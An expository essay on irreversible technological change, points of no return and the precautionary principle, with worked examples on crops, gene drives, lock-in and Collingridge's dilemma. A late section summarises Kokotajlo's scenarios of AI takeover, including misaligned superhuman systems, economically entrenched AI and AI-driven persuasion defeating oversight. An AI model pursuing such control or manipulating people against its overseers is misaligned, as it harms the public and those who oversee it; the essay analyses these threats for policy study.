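# Points of no return in technology as a reason to act before the evidence is complete

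## The argument and the position it opposes

Some technological changes cannot be undone. Nobody can collect a chemical that has spread through an ocean, for example. If a change may become irreversible before anyone understands its dangers, people who wait for complete evidence may get it too late to use it. This is a long-running argument in technology policy for acting early. Regulators, economists and campaigners have made it about climate change and genetically modified food, and some people now make it about advanced artificial intelligence. Their opponents reply that acting ahead of the evidence is guessing, which has drawbacks too.

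Suppose farmers in some country have begun to sow a new pasture grass that a seed company engineered to survive a common weedkiller. It yields well, and more farmers sow it each year. Some ecologists suspect that it will cross with wild grasses and pass on the resistance, while others doubt it. If the worried ecologists are right, resistant weeds will have taken hold everywhere in about six years, and the minister of agriculture will have no way to get rid of them after that. A field study that could settle the question will report in three years. Should the minister restrict the grass now or wait for the study?

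The sixth year in this story is an *irreversible threshold*, a stage after which nobody can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost or within any relevant time. The study would supply *mature evidence*, meaning evidence from actual systems or effects that is good enough to settle a dispute among competent judges who began divided. It would do so after three years, well before the threshold, but the minister can't wait that long because withdrawing the grass also takes time. Suppose inspectors need to trace the fields and farmers need to replace the seed, and that this takes four years. This interval between deciding on a remedy and its taking effect is the *lead time*. The *point of no return*, the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome, is therefore the end of year two, four years before the harm is complete and a year before the study ends.

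### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument for acting early runs as follows.

1. The spread of a technology may cross an irreversible threshold.
2. The point of no return may come before mature evidence about the danger does.
3. Some action available now would lower the chance of crossing the threshold, or limit the damage from crossing it.
4. That action costs less than the risk it removes.
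5. So waiting for mature evidence before acting is a mistake.

Some critics deny premise 1 because they think people could reverse the change without unbearable losses, or that the threshold is fictional. Others deny premise 2 because they think harms tend to appear early and small, and that societies correct them as they go. Defenders of premise 2 usually answer with the technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarizes as limited knowledge early in a technology's development and limited control later. They can also point to harms that surface ten or twenty years after exposure. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) observes that people can reduce the risk of such harms only at the time of exposure.

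Pessimists about control reject premise 3. If the neighbouring country sows the same grass, a ban at home may achieve very little. Critics of premise 4 think that advocates of caution notice what a new technology might take from people but overlook the benefits that people forgo by restricting it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) traces part of that habit to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

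There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, because an action can be better than never acting and still be worse than acting later, once the study is finished. The gap would close if the evidence were certain to come too late, since acting later would not be an option, but premise 2 is only that it *may* come too late. The minister therefore has to weigh against acting now the chance that waiting three years would lead to a better decision.

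### Risk and uncertainty

Arithmetic can sometimes show whether premise 4 is true. Suppose that resistant weeds would cost the country 1,000 million, and that a buffer zone around wild grassland costs 3 million and halves the chance of their spreading. If the chance of spread without the buffer is *p*, the buffer reduces the expected loss by ½ × *p* × 1,000 million, or 500*p* million, which is more than the buffer costs whenever *p* is above 0.6 per cent. If we estimate from long experience with similar crops that *p* is 2 per cent, the minister spends 3 million to save an expected 10 million, and premise 4 is true.

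Decision theorists call this a situation of *risk*: the possible outcomes are known and so are their probabilities. *Uncertainty*, in the usage of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is the situation of someone who knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. Suppose the ecologists will commit themselves only to a figure somewhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The buffer then saves between half a million and 25 million for its 3 million, and nobody can tell whether premise 4 is true. (The encyclopedia adds a third situation, ignorance, in which even the list of outcomes is incomplete. New technologies often put people there.)

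A risk can justify action even when its probability is small, and the more careful critics of precaution agree. Sunstein, who rejects strong versions of precaution, holds that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a good deal of money. The hard disagreement is about cases in which nobody can defend a specific estimate of the probability.

### The case for holding back

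Opponents of early action can care about disaster as much as its advocates do, but they doubt that anyone can judge a harm responsibly before there is something to observe.

Critics of precaution argue that without evidence from actual systems, the choice of which harm to worry about is arbitrary. An ecologist can describe the grass leading to a countryside full of resistant weeds, and an agronomist can just as easily describe a hungry decade after the country bans it and gives up its best pasture. If a bare possibility counts against the grass, it counts equally against the ban, so something other than evidence decides the matter, often how vivid each danger seems. Sunstein invokes the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how readily it comes to mind, and notes that the public worries little about heat waves and a lot about air travel. Officials who defend precaution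 accept part of this objection. The European Commission rules out arbitrary decisions in the name of precaution, and expects regulators to identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the available science as completely as they can before they invoke it.

Attention is also scarce. If all ten of a ministry's toxicologists are studying the grass, nobody is left to study the nitrate in the wells. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) warns philosophers against directing ethical concern to incredible futures and neglecting developments already under way.

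Early measures may also restrict a feature that turns out not to matter, because the people who write them know the technology only in its first form or in the form they imagine it will take. Sunstein points out that a strict limit on one unlikely danger can create new dangers that are at least as likely, for instance by driving people to a more hazardous substitute. The farmers who lose the new grass might go back to an older and more poisonous weedkiller. This shows that early controls can fail or do harm, but the opposing position depends on the claim that they often do, which requires evidence from case histories.

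### Assessment, preparation and restraint

These objections do not bear equally on everything that the minister could do this year. "Early action" covers three quite different things.

*Assessment* means studying a possible harm. The minister could pay for the field trial or a quicker one. *Preparation* means getting ready to respond, for example with a register of every field planted with the new grass, trained inspectors and a store of ordinary seed. *Restraint* means limiting the technology itself, with a buffer zone, a cap on acreage or a ban.

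Assessment, preparation and restraint act on different parts of the timetable. Assessment brings the evidence forward but doesn't slow the spread of the grass. If the point of no return came in year two, a study that reports in year three is too late, however accurate it is, whereas one that reported in eighteen months would have been useful. Preparation shortens the lead time. If the register and the inspectors cut it from four years to one, the point of no return moves from year two to year five, and the three-year study arrives in time. Restraint slows the approach to the threshold. A cap on acreage that delayed the threshold from year six to year nine would also move the point of no return to year five, with the lead time still at four years. Preparation and restraint can thus each give the minister three more years to wait for evidence, but taxpayers bear most of the cost of preparation,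 while farmers and their customers bear most of the cost of restraint.

The charge of arbitrariness is strongest against restraint, which imposes losses on identifiable people to prevent a harm that nobody has shown. It is weak against assessment, because studying a possible harm makes decisions about it less arbitrary. The argument from scarce attention applies to assessment as well, because assessment uses up experts' time. The objection about choosing the wrong target applies less to a register of fields, which is useful against many possible defects in the grass, than to a rule about pollen, which is useful against only one.

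Different kinds of action can therefore require different amounts of evidence. Sunstein sketches such a scale: weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support telling the public, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls. The European Commission likewise counts research programmes and public warnings, as well as binding measures up to a total ban, as applications of the precautionary principle, and it allows that doing nothing may be a proper response. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) also defends preparation, proposing that regulators who know neither the size nor the likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. But in the grass case the evidence stays weak until year three, so a minister who followed a scale based only on strength of evidence, one step at a time, would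 impose controls too late for them to work.

### Two meanings of waiting

Both sides in such disputes say it would be wiser to wait, but they want to delay different things. The worried ecologist wants to delay the technology until people understand it, while the seed company wants to delay the safeguard until someone has shown a need for it. The United Nations favored the first kind of delay in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed while their potential harms are poorly understood. In a 1998 poll that Sunstein cites, nearly a fifth of Americans favored the second kind, agreeing that the country should take no steps with economic costs until "we are sure" global warming is a problem.

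There is an economic case both for delaying a safeguard and for delaying the activity it guards against, because either may have irreversible consequences. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, notes that a safeguard usually involves sunk costs, which cannot be recovered. A power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys cannot return them if the pollution proves harmless. Adopting the safeguard now means giving up the chance to learn first, and an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves this out, so it favours the safeguard too much. But the damage may also be permanent. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years even after drastic cuts in emissions, and a lost ecosystem may never return. Preventing such damage brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, which the ordinary comparison also omits, making the safeguard look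 less worthwhile than it is. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same two opposing effects. Which is stronger depends on the case, particularly on the nature and extent of the uncertainty.

"We do not know enough, so we should wait" is unclear until the speaker says whether the technology or the safeguard should wait. The argument's conclusion is only that delaying the safeguard is a mistake. This is compatible with letting the technology go ahead if the safeguard is a register and a team of inspectors.

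### Principle 15 and the versions of precaution

In 1992, governments adopted the best-known official version of a closely related argument as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental damage.

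Principle 15 covers threats of "serious or irreversible" damage, so a threat can qualify on either ground. But its wording is narrower than its reputation suggests. The only reason for delay it rules out is the lack of *full* certainty. A government may still decline to act because the threat is implausible or the measure would not work. Because measures have to be cost-effective, advocates of action must still establish something like premise 4. The principle restricts delay in adopting safeguards and does not require a technology's development to stop.

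This makes it a *weak* version of the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules holding that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Strong* versions require action where weak ones only permit it, and they tend to shift the burden of proof. The scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 called for precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible, and they wanted the activity's proponent to bear the burden of proof. The strongest version is the prohibitory one in the law professor Richard Stewart's classification, which Sunstein reproduces. It bans any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

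Sunstein accepts the weak versions as truisms and rejects the strong ones as paralysing, because inaction and regulation also carry risks. He is too quick to call the weak versions truisms, since a fifth of a population disagrees with them and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many historical cases in which opponents of regulation argued from the lack of conclusive proof. The five-step argument needs only a weak version. Someone who holds a strong version can drop premise 4, which is a substantial premise.

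The burden of proof matters most while the study is still running, because whoever bears it loses by default until the results come in. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the European Commission's policy, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. When authorities take precautionary action, they may also require a producer or importer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case, not for all products.

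## How a technological change becomes irreversible

The argument for acting early depends on there being irreversible thresholds. A sceptic can object that the word "irreversible" excludes nothing, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concedes the point. If a couple spend July in Greece, they permanently lose the chance to do something else that month. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is also lost permanently. By this standard, a minister who bans the new grass acts as irreversibly as one who permits it, because the grazing lost this summer can't be recovered.

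Sunstein finds two specific ideas in what people mean when they worry about irreversible harm. One comes from economics and concerns the loss of flexibility. In an example he takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still have it felled next year, but if they have it felled, they can't get it back. Felling takes away a choice they might have made better once they knew more. The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something that has no substitute. When a species of tiger dies out, no sum of money makes up for it, because people don't value tigers in the way they value money. Sunstein doesn't claim that this makes tigers infinitely valuable, since people who love their friends still won't spend everything they have on seeing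 them.

An irreversible decision can reduce flexibility without destroying anything unique, or destroy something unique without reducing useful flexibility. Suppose zoologists already knew everything they would ever know about some rare snail. Keeping it alive would preserve no useful flexibility, since no later discovery could improve the decision, but its extinction would still remove something irreplaceable. The owner of a half-built power station can't get the money back or spend it on something else, but there are plenty of other power stations. Sunstein thinks that flexibility better explains what is at stake in climate change, and uniqueness what is at stake in extinction. Only the concern for flexibility yields a rough rule, which is to pay something extra to keep a choice open.

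Irreversibility alone does not justify precaution on either account. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but it does not call for a precautionary policy. The change must also be large and for the worse. Whether it is irreversible depends on which earlier state one hopes to restore. The sixth year of the grass is a threshold if the ecologists want a countryside without resistant weeds, but if they only want farmers to be able to kill weeds, a new weedkiller might restore that ability in year ten.

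### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible changes lie on a continuum, and that it is useful to ask how much reversal would cost. It also matters how long reversal takes and what it fails to restore. A landowner can replant a felled forest for the price of seedlings and labour, but the trees will take eighty years to grow tall, and the beetles that lived only there will not return.

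Whether a change is irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it and when. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts a change as "practically irreversible" if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it by the time in question. An alliance of thirty governments can therefore be able to reverse a change that a single ministry could not, and a change that is irreversible now can become reversible once somebody invents a remedy.

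*Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) models people who choose between two competing technologies and influence one another's choices. A population can get stuck on one technology in a metastable state, which lasts a long time but not for ever, and the model gives the time it takes to switch. This is a helpful way to think about being stuck, but a finite time can still be too long to help a minister dealing with weeds that will persist for two centuries.

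### Destruction, release and publication

A technological change can become hard to reverse in at least five ways. The change stays in place for a different reason in each, so what might undo it also differs.

When a technology helps destroy something, the loss lasts without anything to maintain it. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons. In the nineteenth century, hunters learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting and sent the meat to the cities by rail, and the last known pigeon died in the Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Such a loss can be undone only if a copy survives. Hunters had killed off the wild Arabian oryx by 1972, but zoos had kept a herd, and ten years later keepers were releasing its descendants in Oman. Geneticists may one day give a living pigeon some of the passenger pigeon's traits. Whether that would reverse the extinction depends on what one valued about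 the bird. Sunstein describes a view on which an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river, because the river's history is part of its value. By the same reasoning, an engineered pigeon could not replace the extinct one.

A self-spreading release continues by reproduction even after the original activity ends. In 1935 scientists working for the Queensland sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles in the crop. The toads had little effect on the beetles and have since spread across northern Australia. A *gene drive*, a stretch of DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, would spread similarly within a species. An ordinary gene on one chromosome reaches only half of the offspring. If a drive always works, does its carriers no harm, and enters a population that mates at random, then when a share *q* of the gene copies in one generation lack the drive, *q*² lack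 it in the next. A drive that starts in 1 per cent of the copies is in about 72 per cent after seven generations and more than 99 per cent after nine, which for a mosquito may be less than a year. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1 per cent. Real populations are patchier than this and some would evolve resistance, but the calculation shows why the size of a release is a poor guide to its consequences.

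People can sometimes undo the release of an organism if they catch it while its range is small. Coypu, large South American rodents that escaped from British fur farms in the 1930s, bred in the marshes of East Anglia until trappers removed the last of them in the 1980s. Geneticists have proposed countering a gene drive with a second drive that would overwrite the first. This might remove the harmful trait, but it would leave engineered DNA in the wild population.

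Publication is irreversible because copies are very easy to make and nobody can collect them all. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear weapons as its example, saying that warfare will never be the same now that the world knows how to use them. Knowledge can still be lost, however. When the United States set out to refurbish one of its warheads around 2000, it found that it could no longer make a material inside it, codenamed Fogbank, because the original makers had kept few records and most had left. Recovering the process took years. Governments can also control what people need besides the knowledge, such as plutonium for a nuclear weapon, but they have much less to control when a design needs only an ordinary computer.

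### Entrenchment and political lock-in

A technology becomes entrenched as people adopt it and other things come to depend on it. Electricity is an extreme case. Switching off the grid is physically possible, but too much else would stop with it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* judges that an attempt to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

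Economists study a related effect called *path dependence*, in which past decisions affect later ones, for instance by making some options more expensive. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves *lock-in* for the stricter case, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The standard explanation comes from the economist Brian Arthur. As *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) recounts it, some technologies become more useful to each user as the number of users grows, so a slight early lead attracts more users and grows larger.

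Suppose that farmers choose between two makes of harvester, Red and Blue. A farmer gains 100 a year from the make that suits his land and 80 from the other, plus 1 for every other farmer who owns the same make, because repairers and spare parts are easier to find for a common make. Once Red is more than 20 owners ahead, even farmers whose land suits Blue buy Red, and the lead can only grow. That lead may have begun only because of the order in which farmers happened to visit the dealer. Now suppose that 200 farmers own Red, none owns Blue, and Blue's makers improve it until every farmer would gain 150 a year from it, before counting other owners. If all the farmers switched together, each would gain at least 50 a year, not counting the cost of the new machine. A farmer who switched alone would lose at least 129, so they all stay with Red, even though nobody is defending it.

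One way to replace an entrenched communication standard is for all its users to change to a new version at once. *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (2018) describes this as a "flag day" and notes that it becomes harder to arrange as installations multiply. The Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner, had only a few hundred computers when its operators moved them to a new protocol on a single date in January 1983. Engineers published a successor to part of that protocol in the 1990s, but networks all over the world still run the old version beside it. The other way to replace a standard is to make the new version work with the old one, so that nobody has to move first.

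Forecasts can entrench a technology too. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe Collingridge's "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand rises as forecast and the planners conclude that they were right.

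In political lock-in, unlike entrenchment, a group defends the existing arrangement. Lock-in starts when a technology enriches the group, and continues when the group can turn its gains into power over the rules. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made it profitable to grow short-staple cotton across the American South. Slavery was older than the gin, but the gin gave planters far more to lose from ending it, and the constitution gave slave states additional seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to the number of people they enslaved. From 1836 to 1844 the House refused even to discuss petitions against slavery, and it took a civil war to undo the arrangement.

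People with power over the rules often also have power over what counts as evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that people will overexploit fisheries and similar resources even where laws forbid it, because political pressure leads officials to resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of a larger catch. If they are right, the people with the most to lose from better evidence grow stronger while a society waits for it.

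### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. While a technology is young, people can change it but do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose design and use a government could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the smog or the dependence on oil. Seventy years later everybody could see these problems, but whole cities depended on the car.

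Collingridge claims that people know too little at the early stage to justify controlling a technology, but how much they need to know depends on how burdensome the control is. An engineer in 1908 could not have justified a ban on petrol engines, but a vague worry about fumes might have justified paying two chemists to measure them. His claim that control is slow and expensive at the late stage fits entrenchment and political lock-in much better than the other mechanisms, because control is impossible once a species is extinct or a gene drive has spread everywhere.

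In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that development runs from an early, pliable stage to a late, rigid one, though Collingridge was not very specific about when the early stage ends. The second is that people need factual knowledge of a technology's consequences. The third is that politicians and other outsiders control the technology. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that these assumptions still hold. Much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so assessors can debate the purpose before anyone knows the consequences, and the researchers can help steer the work.

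This helps with harms that follow from a technology's purpose. It would have done little in 1908 to prevent smog, which was an unintended effect of cars. A technology can also be harder to change at an early stage than either side assumes. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, observes that expectations about a technology turn into "soft requirements" for its development while it still exists mainly in laboratories.

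### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. Most people who tried to escape it wanted better forecasts, an approach he considered hopeless. He agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that people will always make mistakes, and concluded that they should choose technologies that let them correct those mistakes. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of an easily corrected, or *corrigible*, decision. If it is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does only a little damage, which they can repair quickly and at little expense.

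Some technologies show early signs that they will be hard to reverse. Genus and Stirling list the signs that Collingridge used in his studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Large units are often cheaper to run if all goes well, so staying flexible can cost more. Suppose a utility expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can order one large station for 1,000 million, or build up to twenty 50-megawatt stations, one after another, at 55 million each. If demand grows as forecast, the small stations cost 100 million more. If demand grows by only 600 megawatts, the utility can stop after twelve small stations, having spent 660 million, which is 340 million less than the large station would have cost.

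Whether to pay for this flexibility depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong. The small stations are the better choice on average if the chance of the lower demand is above about 23 per cent. Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that this decision requires estimating such chances, which Collingridge had said nobody could do. Knowing that mistakes will happen is not enough, because they may be too rare or trivial to justify the cost of correcting them quickly. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, let alone the damage it would prevent.

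Collingridge argued that we can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting its surroundings. We can rank options this way, since twenty small stations are plainly easier to stop building than one big one, but Croy is right that we can't decide how much to give up for flexibility without some prediction. Croy also thinks that ignorance is rarely total. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and a rough forecast may be enough to tell whether the chance is nearer 5 per cent or 50. He proposes as a compromise that some of the options under development be corrigible, but not all of them. Liebert and Schmidt similarly worry that Collingridge's criteria, if taken seriously, might put an end to new technologies.

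Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. They complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but neglect his remedy. Genus and Stirling read that remedy as a demand for openness, diversity, small steps and a say for people whom technology policy usually leaves out. They admit that Collingridge never explained how to identify those people or give them real influence, and that small steps are hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to need fast and sweeping ones. Collingridge also wanted rival interests to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes can stop a bad project before it starts, but they also let its beneficiaries block corrections once it is under way.

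Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to treating Collingridge's dilemma as a problem with a solution, because anyone who does so already regards the future as something to design. The objection applies less to Collingridge's remedy than it would to a forecast, since the remedy asks people only to stay able to change their minds. For a publication or a release that spreads by itself, however, they can do that only beforehand. The decision to release the toads can't be corrected once they are out, so Collingridge's advice amounts to keeping them in the enclosure until someone has tested them on the beetles.

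### Entrenched technologies that people abandoned

People have given up established technologies many times, so entrenchment can be reversed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators generally lag behind innovation and then catch up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

Some reversals went further and removed the technology itself. Britain's early railways used tracks of different widths, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled the resulting "gauge war", as a political decision that steered a whole industry. The Great Western Railway lost, but it kept its tracks, which were more than two feet wider than the standard, for another 46 years. During that time it laid a third rail along many of its lines so that trains of either width could run,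 and in May 1892 about four thousand men converted the last stretches over a weekend.

All of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on the morning of 3 September 1967. About 83 per cent of voters had rejected the idea in a referendum twelve years earlier, but Parliament went ahead. The switch was easier than it might seem because most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left.

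Nuclear power is a harder test, because Collingridge saw it as the clearest example of his dilemma. The German government agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase it out, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It agreed in 2021 to pay the utilities about 2.4 billion euros in compensation, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

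In each case a working substitute already existed, and a company, parliament or government had the authority to make everyone switch. The Great Western and the Germans also took decades, which let them use up some of the old equipment before replacing it, and the Germans compensated the owners of the rest. Where these conditions are missing, reversal may well fail. Three successes cannot show how often it fails, because failures attract less attention. But they do suggest that entrenchment alone usually makes a change slow to reverse, not irreversible.

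A long lead time is dangerous when the technology is meanwhile destroying something irreplaceable or releasing something that cannot be taken back. Germany has closed its nuclear reactors but still has no permanent place to put their waste. CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, remain in the air long after factories in most of the world stopped making them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* therefore counts late regulation as a success only where nature can absorb the damage without sudden collapse until regulators catch up.

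## Why the last chance to act may come before the evidence

The minister's last chance to stop the resistant weeds came four years before the harm was complete. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argued that people who plan for a distant danger often overlook this gap, and measure the time they have left by the date of the harm when they should measure it by the point of no return.

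Kokotajlo was writing for people who wanted careers in making advanced AI less dangerous. They tended to ask when AI systems might seize political control of the world, to avoid spending years training for work that would start too late. He describes three ways it could be too late well before such a takeover. In the first, a developer has built a system more capable than any human and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled at that point, though the takeover itself might take several more years. In the second, weaker systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion,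 and the richest political factions have used it so well that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the danger seriously.

Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how likely these stories are, but they show that influence can disappear long before the harm arrives. In the two about money and persuasion, people can still switch the machines off, but those who want to can't get others to agree, as happens when a technology is entrenched. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about catastrophes in general. Ord gives the example of climate change, whose effects lag far behind their causes, and advises focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

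### The lead-time condition

Suppose a factory is leaking a cleaning solvent into the ground, and the solvent will reach a town's wells in year 20. In year 12 it will sink into fractured rock, and after that nobody will be able to pump it out or keep it from reaching the wells. Engineers could stop it before then with an underground barrier that takes five years to build.

The irreversible threshold is year 12, eight years before the harm. The barrier takes five years to build, so the point of no return is year 7. Suppose a geological survey will settle whether the solvent is heading for the wells, and the results will arrive in year 9. If the town waits for them, it will finish the barrier in year 14, two years too late, even though the harm will still be eleven years away when the results arrive.

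If *E* is the date of mature evidence, *L* the lead time and *T* the date of the threshold, then waiting for the evidence can work only if

*E* + *L* ≤ *T*.

This condition does not include the date of the harm, and it can also favour waiting. If the survey results came in year 6, the town could still finish the barrier in year 11, so anyone who wanted to start digging in year 2 would have to explain what the town would gain by not waiting four years for them.

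In practice, the condition often makes waiting look safer than it is. It assumes that people decide as soon as the evidence is complete. If the council needs two years to accept the survey and raise the money, the survey has to be finished by year 5. The condition also assumes that the lead time stays the same. If the solvent also spreads sideways, the barrier might take half a year longer to build for every year of delay. Engineers who start in year 4 would then need seven years and finish in year 11, but those who start in year 5 would need seven and a half and finish six months after the threshold. Political opposition has a similar effect in Kokotajlo's story about the economy, because the later people begin trying to slow AI down, the longer their campaign will take.

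### Influence that fades

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, some readers objected that influence doesn't end on a particular day. One of them pointed out that a point of no return exists only relative to the remedies available. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong your net is, so you can't use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy. The same reader suggested that people have been losing influence over AI little by little for decades. Kokotajlo had allowed in the post that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. He replied that he had always meant the date to be relative to a particular group and the influence it still has.

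The objection is correct, and year 7 should be treated as the last chance for the barrier only. The town could wait until year 18 to start a filtration plant, which takes two years to build, but the plant would protect only the people who drink the water and would leave the solvent in the rock. Each remedy has its own deadline, and the remedies that remain available longest may be the worst ones.

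Suppose the town's influence falls by 10 per cent a year instead of ending on a single date, so the same effort begun a year later prevents only 90 per cent as much harm. After three years, about 73 per cent of the influence remains (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the town wants to prevent as much harm as it can, waiting three years is worthwhile only if what it learns makes its effort at least about 37 per cent more effective (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37). If influence falls by 5 per cent a year, a 17 per cent improvement is enough, and if it falls by 20 per cent, the effort must become nearly twice as effective.

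An improvement of 37 per cent may or may not be hard to achieve. Suppose the solvent is coming from one of two tanks, and the town can afford a barrier around only one. If it has no idea which tank is leaking, it has an even chance of choosing correctly today, and a three-year survey that identified the tank would double the effectiveness of the barrier. Waiting is then clearly better, since 73 per cent of the original influence, well aimed, beats an even chance at all of it. But if the engineers are already 80 per cent sure which tank it is, the survey improves their aim by only a quarter, and they should start digging. (This leaves out the money that the town saves if the survey shows that it needs no barrier, which belongs to the value of keeping a choice open.)

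The same arithmetic applies to a sharp threshold whose date nobody knows. If the last opportunity has a 10 per cent chance of passing unnoticed each year, the chance that it is still there after three years is also 73 per cent. Someone planning in advance can therefore treat a gradual loss and an unpredictable sudden one alike. The difference matters later, because people can notice their influence fading and hurry up, but a sudden loss comes without warning.

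Influence can also grow. Another commenter remarked that people will know more tomorrow and be able to do more. Drilling may become cheaper, or a scare in a neighbouring town may make the council willing to spend. The rate of decline therefore has to be measured, and nobody has done that for most new technologies. The 10 per cent here is only an illustration.

### Where the evidence comes from

How soon the evidence matures depends on how it arises. Some evidence arrives with time. As long as the town tests its tap water, for example, it will find the solvent in year 20 even if nobody suspected a leak. But this kind of evidence comes from the harm itself, so it arrives too late whenever the threshold comes before the harm.

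Other evidence becomes available only if someone collects it. The geologists can't do their survey without boreholes, and a council that votes to wait but doesn't pay for the drilling will know as little in year 9 as it did in year 1. Anyone who proposes to wait for such evidence should be able to say who is collecting it and when they will report.

Some evidence becomes available only after the threshold is crossed. A cage trial, for example, can't show how a gene drive would spread through a whole continent's mosquitoes. Such evidence always comes too late to prevent the crossing, however quickly people could respond. Whichever side bears the burden of proof therefore loses permanently, because no study done beforehand could settle the question.

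Ecologists have a related problem with lakes that turn from clear to murky when they receive too much phosphorus. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, note that in the models then available, estimates of a lake's behaviour became most reliable only after the lake had crossed the threshold. But people may be able to find the thresholds of systems whose transitions they can watch repeatedly, according to a passage from Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, that Kloor (2009) reproduces in *Just Before Collapse*. There are many lakes, so the owners of one can learn from others that have already turned murky.

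Humanity as a whole has no other civilisation whose disasters it can learn from, and the philosopher Bostrom bases an argument on this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by suffering them and adjusting, but an existential disaster would leave no second attempt. Bostrom concludes that people have to anticipate such dangers, take decisive preventive action and accept the sacrifices this requires.

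In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller replies that this underestimates us. He thinks humans are not powerful enough to build something that would annihilate them all, and can recover from the mistakes they make in the normal course of science. Humanity's record of recovering from every mistake so far is weaker support for Fuller than it seems, because any species able to look back on its history would find the same record, however narrowly it had escaped.

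A better reply to Bostrom is that people may be able to learn about a final disaster from smaller, similar failures. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and found nothing. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site, a lesson it learned without a nuclear war. Trial and error can do some good where small failures resemble the large one, so Bostrom's argument is strongest where they don't.

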